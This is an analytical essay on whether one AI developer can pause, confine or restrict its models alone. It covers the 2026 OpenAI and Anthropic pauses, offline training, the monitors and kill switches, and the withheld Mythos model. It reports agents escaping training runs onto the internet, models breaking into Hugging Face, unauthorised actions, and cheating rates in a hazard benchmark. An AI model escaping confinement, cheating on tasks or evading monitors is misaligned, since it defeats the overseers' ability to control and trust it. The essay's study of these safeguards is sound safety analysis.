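Independent rankings show no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic lost their positions because of the pauses. Their best models led Artificial Analysis's index in October and November. OpenAI released two flagship models about ten weeks apart, with its second pause in between. It also announced on 8 September, 11 days after the large run restarted, that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios.

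But OpenAI and Anthropic paused at about the same time, so neither had much chance to pull ahead while the other was paused. A company that kept training would be a better comparison. Google may be one, since OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading laboratories that had disclosed a pause when Nolan wrote on 2 September. In mid-November, Google's best model still ranked behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

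A delay of two or three weeks would be hard to see in such rankings. They cover models already on sale, whose developers may have finished most of the training before pausing. The hold on OpenAI's largest run affected later versions of Astra, so some of the setback may have affected the November release. Any setback from Anthropic's delay in pre-training will appear only when its next model would otherwise have been ready.

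These pauses do not show that a leading developer can pause alone without losing its lead. The completed pauses lasted weeks, and much of the companies' work continued. Both companies also had security failures to repair, and any developer in their position would have had to stop some training to find out how its agents were getting onto the internet, whatever it thought about the AI race. Nobody has yet tested what happens to a leading developer that stops all its training for six months because it fears what the next model might do.

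### Lone pauses as signals

Anthropic objects that a lone pause would mostly change who leads. Supporters of such a pause reply that this ignores how others would react. In their scenario, Anthropic would stop improving its models for three months, put its staff to work on safety, let outsiders check that it had stopped, and ask its rivals to join. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said that they would stop if others did, so a public halt would put them under pressure to keep their word. They also argue that governments would see that Anthropic meant its warnings, and that few rivals could catch up in three months.

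Advocates of a lone pause often cite Anthropic's decision earlier in 2026 not to release a Mythos model to the public immediately. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency then called for a German AI safety institute, which some observers had thought very unlikely. Sceptics answer that Mythos was an unusually clear case because the danger was specific, anyone could understand it, and banks with large security budgets told the US Treasury that it was real. They argue that a pause over a general fear of losing control would be easier to dismiss as arrogance or hype, especially if the company resumed without having solved anything.

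The sceptics also think that a company can make such a gesture only once, and that it would work better later, when more researchers at other laboratories share the concern. Until then, they would rather a careful company used its market share and government contacts to argue for a joint halt. But short pauses, at least, are repeatable, since OpenAI paused twice in three months and expects to do so again.

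Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone who was only pretending. Suppose a company gains 3 from looking careful, through easier recruitment and friendlier regulators, and a pause costs it 2. A company that cares nothing about safety would then pause too, so its rivals couldn't infer its beliefs from the pause. If the pause costs 5, a company that doesn't care about safety would lose 2 by pausing. Only a company that values the added safety at more than 2 would pause, so rivals could infer that it does.

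The pauses of 2026 seem to have required relatively little sacrifice. They set the companies back a few weeks and also benefited them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without its August pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan describes them as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers leave. Their concern may still be sincere, but a rival couldn't infer much from these pauses about how OpenAI or Anthropic would behave if stopping required a far greater sacrifice.

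OpenAI's two-week halt and Anthropic's pause were also weak signals because of their timing. OpenAI announced its halt after it was over, and Anthropic didn't disclose its pause until most of the training had resumed, so rivals had little or no chance to join. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, a commitment has no effect if the other team can't see it. OpenAI's hold on its largest run and its September pause were public while they lasted, so they are better tests of whether rivals will join a pause.

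On 12 September, between the two pauses, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Advocates of unilateral pauses would expect this. But the incidents would probably have pushed the companies in the same direction even if nobody had paused, and endorsing a slower pace does not commit a company to stopping a training run. Gizmodo had already accused the laboratories of paying lip service to a coordinated slowdown while they continued to train and release new models.

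There is less evidence that the pauses persuaded the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. Later that month President Donald Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers, but afterwards told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. Members of Congress did step up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a 10 August article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office (2026), which presented this as part of the reaction to the security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI hadn't yet announced its halt in RL, so the incidents explain the lawmakers' interest better than the pause does.

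Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing should give a laboratory enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than last a fixed time, and that OpenAI's August pause could guide others. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, also welcomes the slowdowns but wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Their views are compatible, because one company can work out how to pause a training run safely, and what to check before restarting, without persuading others to stop.

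### Whether it matters who leads

Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally would be much weaker if all leading developers were equally careful, because a change of leader would then do no harm. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, offers some evidence on whether they are equally careful. Gray Swan put AI agents through 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated on their tasks.

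| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The cheating rates vary widely, which supports the claim that it matters whose models people use, but they give Anthropic little reason to fear pausing. If Anthropic had stopped in November, the lead would have passed to OpenAI, whose model cheated about a fifth as often. OpenAI had more reason to fear a pause of its own, because Anthropic would have taken the lead. The change would be far worse if all three leading companies stopped and xAI took over, but xAI was well behind. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in November that its forthcoming Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5.

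The two Google models differ more from each other than the better one does from OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so a developer's name is a poor way to predict how its next model will behave. OpenAI's models also changed quickly. OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without the usual safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running lines of research, so the pause can't explain much of the improvement. But if one company's models can improve that much in a single generation, a safety ranking of developers may be out of date by the time a pause ends.

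Cheating is also only part of what makes a leader dangerous. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs could do more harm than one that cheats in half of them, if it is much more capable or the few times it cheats are serious. The figures don't measure how well a company protects its models from theft, or whether it would stop if it found something alarming.

### How far a company can judge its own safety

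A developer that acts alone also has to decide for itself whether a pause is necessary. Anthropic decided in August that it wasn't. The company claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing something their developer didn't intend. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, agrees with that claim as a best guess.

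METR thinks the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gives less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This reason weakens as models become more capable. METR also calls Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and is not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. So Anthropic may well have been right that it didn't need to pause, but it might have reached the same conclusion even if a pause had been necessary.

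After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would have had only the public version. An earlier METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about the dangers of automated AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample.

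OpenAI had the same difficulty in deciding when to restart. It resumed its large run on 28 August because it believed that its new requirements were in place. Twenty-three days later, an agent got onto the internet from a training run, which OpenAI had assumed in its safety case was impossible. OpenAI also concedes that, with hindsight, signals before the Hugging Face incident could have triggered an earlier response. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

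Outside review can correct some of these errors, but it was too slow to settle whether Anthropic should pause in August. METR published its verdict on the July models on 20 October, more than nine weeks after Anthropic said no pause was required. By then the paused training had long since resumed, and Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

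## Confinement by a single developer: offline training and the withheld Mythos model

OpenAI and Anthropic resumed training in 2026 under tighter confinement than before, and each company adopted its restrictions without waiting for the other. Development can continue under these restrictions, so a developer can keep them in place for much longer than a pause. A developer can also confine a finished model by restricting who may use it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026.

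### Training without the live internet

On 23 October OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models use a stored copy of the web instead. According to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, OpenAI will keep this restriction until it has stronger security. The company also admits that it cannot yet isolate the models completely, because some monitoring and testing need outside connections.

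OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI places three barriers around a model during research. A sandbox limits its permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet.

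OpenAI is strictest at this stage partly because the models have not finished their safety training. Researchers also sometimes run them in large teams, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

Automated monitors review them instead. The first detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A job now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

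OpenAI built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that output also stops if the system fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to decide. On 20 September, an agent reached a public chatbot from a training run. The monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster switch alone would have saved little time if most of the two and a half hours went on working out what had happened.

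Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. After the July incidents, Anthropic also built a classifier that can block a model's attempt to leave a test environment before the model carries it out. The classifier is a simple guardrail, and LawZero wants to use non-agentic predictors as guardrails. By October, Anthropic had switched off live web access in its internal evaluations too, according to Kitson.

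### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. Inference means running a model to produce output, which a developer does constantly during reinforcement learning. If all of a developer's work were monitored inference, it would get about 17% less done on the same chips. After six months it would be about a month behind, a longer delay than OpenAI's two-week pause. If only a quarter of its computing went to such inference, it would be little more than a week behind.

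OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. It could also avoid the delay by spending money on more chips. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so its investors are paying for now.

Anthropic's largest known sacrifice was its employees' time. From April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and some researchers left pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers were away for three months on average, Anthropic gave up 37 years of one engineer's work, along with most of the new features its product teams would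 have built. This loss was substantial but temporary, whereas OpenAI will have to pay for monitoring for as long as it trains models this way.

### Why developers confine their own models

A developer has selfish reasons to confine a model because it would suffer some of the damage from an escape. In July, OpenAI's models compromised part of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic feared that well-resourced attackers would try to steal Mythos, that its models might break out of the company's systems, and that somebody might use a model to break into them. A company whose model hacks outsiders may also have to compensate them and may lose the confidence of its customers and investors.

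Suppose confinement costs a developer $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious break-in from 10% to 2%. A break-in would do $1 billion of damage, and the developer would bear 30% of it through repairs, compensation and lost sales. Confinement then saves the developer an expected 8% of $300 million, or $24 million a year, so it is worth the cost regardless of what rivals do. If the developer bore only 20% of the damage, it would save $16 million and have no financial reason to confine the model, although confinement would still reduce the total expected damage by $80 million a year.

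This is why a single developer can adopt confinement during training more easily than a pause. A developer that bears enough of the damage gains by restraining itself whatever the others do, which is not true in a prisoner's dilemma.

The incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion on its stock market debut in November, according to Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*. An AI catastrophe could do far more damage than that, and other people would bear the rest. Anthropic's managers might still want to prevent this additional damage, since they could be among the victims, but protecting shareholders' money gives them no further reason to.

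### Harm from rivals, and the temptation to economise

A developer that confines its own models is still exposed to other developers' models. In the hypothetical example with three developers, one developer making itself much safer lowered the total risk by only about a quarter. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by confining its own models, because the models that broke in belonged to OpenAI.

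Some of the benefit reaches rivals. Kitson reports that OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers in tests that used hundreds of billions of tokens, and sent fixes for the weaknesses they found to the Linux kernel and other open-source projects. Any developer that uses the same software can use those fixes for free. A developer that shares its confinement methods also makes it easier for others to be careful, which in the *Racing to the Precipice* model would let the leader be safer.

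The financial case for confinement can disappear when a race becomes closer. If a delay to research raised the cost in the example from $20 million to $30 million, the developer that bears 30% of the damage would no longer gain from confinement. Both companies had economised on safeguards before July. OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which a model used tools. Anthropic monitored some dangerous tests in real time, but it generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. For its high-risk tests, it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Both companies extended their monitoring after the incidents showed the damage these gaps could cause.

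The same pressure could return when memories of the incidents fade. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. OpenAI has promised to keep training offline only until its security is better, and OpenAI itself will decide when that is.

OpenAI also loosens confinement when a model leaves the research stage. Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets its staff use it for ordinary work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and first tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. A model without this access would be of little use to a programmer, so a developer that kept every barrier in place would lose much of the help it gets from its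 own AI. Offline training therefore protects against an accident during the research stage, but the developer has to rely more on the model's good behaviour once staff start using it.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public, to protect people from what other users might do with it. Anthropic judged that models like Mythos Preview, a general-purpose system, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

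Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to have them first. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous answers, and planned to test new ones on a less capable model. Paulo Carvão called the arrangement "a departure from how proprietary frontier models have been released so far" (Carvão, 2026, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*). The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

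Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, which they could use to search their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

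### What defenders found and fixed

Early on, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic announced the project. By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026).

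Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's own scans had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, of which its staff had been able to check about 6,000. By November the number in its public ledger had risen to 37,966. According to the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had made 7,349 of these public and marked 217 as fixed. In the two months after the start of September, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

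VulnCheck also doubts the quality of the findings. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of the findings it has checked are real, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about their software. One project is too small a sample to judge the findings overall, but it does show that volunteers spend time on reports they end up rejecting.

*Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compares VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and finds it only partly justified. It explains that the ledger covers only the open-source findings that Anthropic reports itself. If Microsoft or Cisco used Mythos to find a flaw in its own products and quietly fixed it, the ledger would not include the fix. The 217 fixes are therefore a minimum, and the true total could be many times higher.

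Even so, the ledger is a fair guide to the open-source part of the project, where people have become the bottleneck. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that outside experts agree. Anthropic offered partners credits they could spend on finding flaws, worth up to 25 times the money it gave to open-source security organisations. More money for those organisations might have done more good, because a flaw that defenders know about but haven't fixed is still there when attackers get a similar model.

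### Whether selected customers gained a private advantage

Critics of selective access can object that Anthropic gave some of the world's richest companies a private advantage. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, so it could search its systems with a tool that most other banks did not have. All eleven partners are based in the United States. Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, also got the model, while smaller software firms had to wait.

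Anthropic's best defence is that its partners' software is very widely used. When Apple or Microsoft fixes an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who work for competitors. This applies much less to a bank that secures its own internal systems. Anthropic also asked partners to share what they learned, but only "to the extent they're able", and it promised to report publicly within 90 days on whatever it could disclose. Outsiders cannot see most of the partners' fixes, so they cannot tell how much of the benefit reached the public.

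Wider access would have been fairer, but it would have weakened the confinement because every additional user could misuse the model or lose control of it. Claude models took unauthorised actions even in security tests run by trusted outside organisations, where they ran without their usual safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. Anthropic then asked every organisation that does such tests to cut off internet access by default, check the isolation before each evaluation, and monitor the model while it works.

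In October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply. This partly answers the objection, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. In April, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such projects, which would at least take that decision away from a company that sells to the applicants.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

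By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up the income from selling its best model to the public. It also gave away usage credits worth up to $100 million at its own prices, though providing that usage presumably cost it less. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so Anthropic still had some paying customers for the model, including several of the world's largest technology companies.

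Anthropic lost public sales of the model for about two months. On 9 June, according to mythos.one, it released two models of the same class. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone but passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 was available to trusted partners and lacked some of those safeguards. Anthropic could then sell most of the model's abilities and withhold mainly the most dangerous ones.

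Anthropic also kept using Mythos Preview, for example to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes. A company that pauses gives up the next model entirely, whereas Anthropic could build on this one while withholding it from the public. That helps explain why Anthropic was still at or near the top of the rankings in the autumn. The restraint clearly did not ruin the company, which was valued at $2 trillion in November, though the valuation doesn't prove that restraint was good for business.

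Anthropic also gained influence. Mythos led the Trump administration to take on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as gatekeeper of the industry. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI now also releases some models to selected partners first. OpenAI may have adopted that policy independently, since its own framework required strict safeguards for dangerous models.

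But Anthropic wrote in April that the new hacking abilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". It did not argue for a slower race. By announcing what Mythos could do, it also let its rivals know how far behind they were. In some of the race models, knowing this makes laggards take more risks.

### How long the defenders had

OpenAI needed between three and five months to match Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, depending on what counts as a match.

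| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners | 2 months |
| Early July | OpenAI's research models break into Hugging Face during a test | 3 months |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra has "critical" hacking abilities | 4 months |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | 5 months |

The August date is probably the best choice. OpenAI's "critical" level describes a model that can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own, which is close to how Anthropic described Mythos. The July break-in was dangerous, but it doesn't establish that the models were as good as Mythos across many kinds of software, and nobody has published a direct comparison that would settle this. Progress was also fast in general. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, the best models went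 from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

Anthropic itself was ahead for longer than four months. It was already training Mythos Preview in February, and some partners had used it for several weeks before the announcement. Most other defenders had less time, because they got access later or not at all.

The defenders' head start did not necessarily end when OpenAI caught up, because OpenAI also reserves some of its models' strongest hacking abilities for vetted defenders, through its Daybreak programme. As long as every developer that reaches this level restricts access, attackers must steal a model, bypass its safeguards or wait. The head start ends once any developer releases an equivalent model without restrictions.

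That developer is likely to be one that publishes its models' weights, since it can't take them back or control who uses them. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the top closed ones on cybersecurity. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due in October or November. In that case, if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to keep such models confined, defenders would have had two or three months more than the four that Anthropic could secure alone. At the pace of the last entries in Anthropic's ledger, open-source maintainers would have fixed about 20 more flaws in those extra months.

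## Whether one developer can stay with non-agentic systems

A developer that builds only non-agentic systems gives up the income from selling agents, which customers increasingly want, for as long as it keeps that policy. A developer that confines its models can still sell agents. People have argued since 2012 about whether a developer that sells only non-agentic systems can withstand competition.

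### Tool AI and the first replies

The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit that studied how to give a superintelligent agent goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that it had neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI. (Holden Karnofsky then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. He later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy.)

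Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating from their data which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then describes that action to a person, whereas an agent carries it out. He thought practically all existing software could run as a tool. He expected the same of general AI, because a programmer who can separate calculating an action from carrying it out can leave out the second step.

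Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. He replied that anyone so reckless would not wait for a theory of safe goals either, so the right response was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. That is a good answer to the institute, but it doesn't help a developer acting alone, who cannot stop anyone else.

Karnofsky also suggested that people could gradually let a tool collect more of its own data, skipping human review of steps that had proved reliable. A business would have the same reason to skip review of other steps, and if it skipped enough of them, the tool would become an agent.

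Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute. West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, summarises two of his points, that tool AI is hard to build and that it isn't obviously how general AI should or will develop. One difficulty is explaining a plan to the person who must approve it. A chess program may choose a move by searching through billions of sequences, which nobody can read, so the user has to take its advice on trust. Plenty of software also acts without asking. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and a trading program places orders within microseconds, because getting human advice wouldn't be worthwhile.

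### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* turns the point about speed into a general argument based on Amdahl's law. Under that law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to take up most of the time.

The faster an AI works, the more output a firm gives up by having a person approve its results. Suppose an AI needs 60 minutes for a task and a person needs 10 minutes to approve the result. Removing the person shortens the job from 70 minutes to 60, so the firm gets about 17% more done. If a better AI needs only one minute and approval still takes 10, removing the person shortens the job from 11 minutes to one, and the firm gets eleven times as much done.

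The person's approval may also lose its value. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Users who seldom overrule a system also lose the skill to do so.

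Gwern adds that people want results more than advice. A driver, for example, wants to reach a destination, and directions are only a substitute for getting there. Law, fear of rare disasters and worries about hacking may slow the shift to agents, or stop it in some fields, but the commercial pressure remains.

Besides this argument about sales, Gwern makes the more original claim that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its actions can choose how it learns. It can choose, for instance, which examples to study. If the points on a line belong to one class up to some boundary and to another class after it, a learner given random labelled examples needs roughly 1,000 of them to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length. A learner that picks each example can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs about ten.

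A system can also choose how long to compute on a hard question, search for better designs for itself, and run experiments. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. Similarly, a robot arm has to learn to grip by trying movements and adjusting to the results, because a record of random movements would contain few or no successful grips.

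Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act and simply answer, so with enough training it should match a tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps.

The claim about learning is weaker than the one about speed, because Gwern uses "action" very broadly. His examples include attention, the mechanism that gives some parts of a model's input more weight than others, and automated searches for better model designs. A developer can use both to build a system that only answers questions. The developer would have to give up training on long chains of action, such as reinforcement learning on programming and office work. The trivial proof also covers only ability, and a hospital that fears an agent's mistakes may prefer a system that cannot act at all.

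### Drexler's case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to build a general agent with goals of its own. Customers pay for services, such as a translation, a spacecraft design or a medical treatment, and no single service needs every ability. Many systems with limited tasks could together do everything a general agent could, including developing new services. Engineers could test the parts separately and have rival systems check one another's proposals.

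Drexler accepts that speed favours AI control of what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually allow more time. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one from a short list on instinct. He therefore expects leaders to keep their authority without losing much to competitors that hand decisions over to AI.

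Drexler's argument supports non-agentic companies less than it seems to, because his services include agents, provided that their tasks are stable and bounded. He mainly objects to self-modifying agents that pursue broad goals. Even on his account, a company that sold no agents would lose the tactical work. He also thinks somebody will probably build the dangerous kind of agent unless others actively prevent it, since so many people want to. Gwern and Drexler agree that AI will take over quick, repetitive decisions, but disagree about whether the pressure to use agents ends there.

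### From chatbots to agents, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the evidence was mixed. Chatbots, trained mainly to predict text, answered questions on almost any subject but did very little by themselves. They were far more general than Google Maps, and far more intelligent than one would expect from Gwern's argument, given how little agency they had. But the difference between tool and agent was small. Gwern notes that GPT-3, a language model trained only on prediction, could already imitate agents well.

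Developers then trained the models to act. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. This rose to an hour and a half a year later and to 12 hours the year after that. Customers can easily supervise a four-minute task step by step, but when they delegate 12 hours of work, they want to do something else in the meantime.

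OpenAI released Codex, its agent for programming and other computer work, in April 2025, and its use grew very quickly. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, over six times as many as in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By October, Codex and ChatGPT for Work together had more than 40 million, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). Part of that increase came from the Codex desktop app becoming the new ChatGPT desktop app in July.

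*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly tenfold rise, during the first half of 2026, in the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. More than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business purposes, and 98% of employees use it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*). These employees could have kept using a chatbot for free, so their choice is good evidence for Gwern's view of what users want.

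Revenue figures suggest the same, though they don't separate agents from chatbots. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has 11,900 customers that spend over $100,000, while its business users who don't write code average less than $75 a month. A firm would need more than 111 such users to spend $100,000 in a year, so programmers and their agents probably account for many of the large customers.

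Gwern has therefore been right about the market. Drexler's division between tactics and strategy has also held up, since people still decide what most agents work on. But a developer that had stayed with question-answering since 2023 would have missed the fastest-growing part of the business.

### Agents that speed up their owners' research

A developer that refuses to build agents also does without them in its own laboratory. Anthropic's history suggests that this could substantially reduce its engineers' output. Anthropic's engineers each merged about as much code per day in 2024 as in 2021, even though by 2024 they could copy suggestions from a chatbot. Their output began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026, when it could work alone for hours. The models were also becoming more intelligent, so agency can't explain the whole increase.

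By autumn the figures were much higher. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports Anthropic's latest figures on code, which come from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic had used ratings from its own models to estimate Claude's share of research. OpenAI published its estimates in a report on research acceleration on 18 November.

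| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code written by Claude | Over 80% (May) | Over 90% (September) |
| Code per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter) | Over 45 times (third quarter) |
| Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude, under human supervision | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |

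OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users.

Anthropic itself warned in June that counting lines of code overstates productivity. METR calculated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, far less than the 45-fold increase in code. Amdahl's law explains much of this gap. If writing code had taken half the time needed for an advance, writing it instantly would only double the pace, because researchers would still wait for experiments to run and for people to review the results. Anthropic expects to remove more of these delays. Willison (2026) quotes its prediction that Claude will find "compute multipliers", which get more out of the same computing power, entirely by itself.

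By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

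The two statements could both be true. Progress tends to slow as the easy improvements run out, so AI might be keeping the pace steady when it would otherwise have fallen. In July, Anthropic excluded this case from its threshold for automated research. A developer considering going without agents should still count it, because the developer would fall behind rivals that use them even if those rivals' progress looked no faster than before.

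Suppose a developer that chooses to work without agents starts three months ahead of a rival, measured in months of progress at its own pace. If the rival moves *f* times as fast, the lead shrinks by *f* − 1 months each month and lasts 3/(*f* − 1) months.

| Rival's pace compared with the abstainer's | How long a three-month lead lasts |
|---|---|
| The same | Indefinitely |
| 1.1 times | 30 months |
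| 1.5 times | 6 months |
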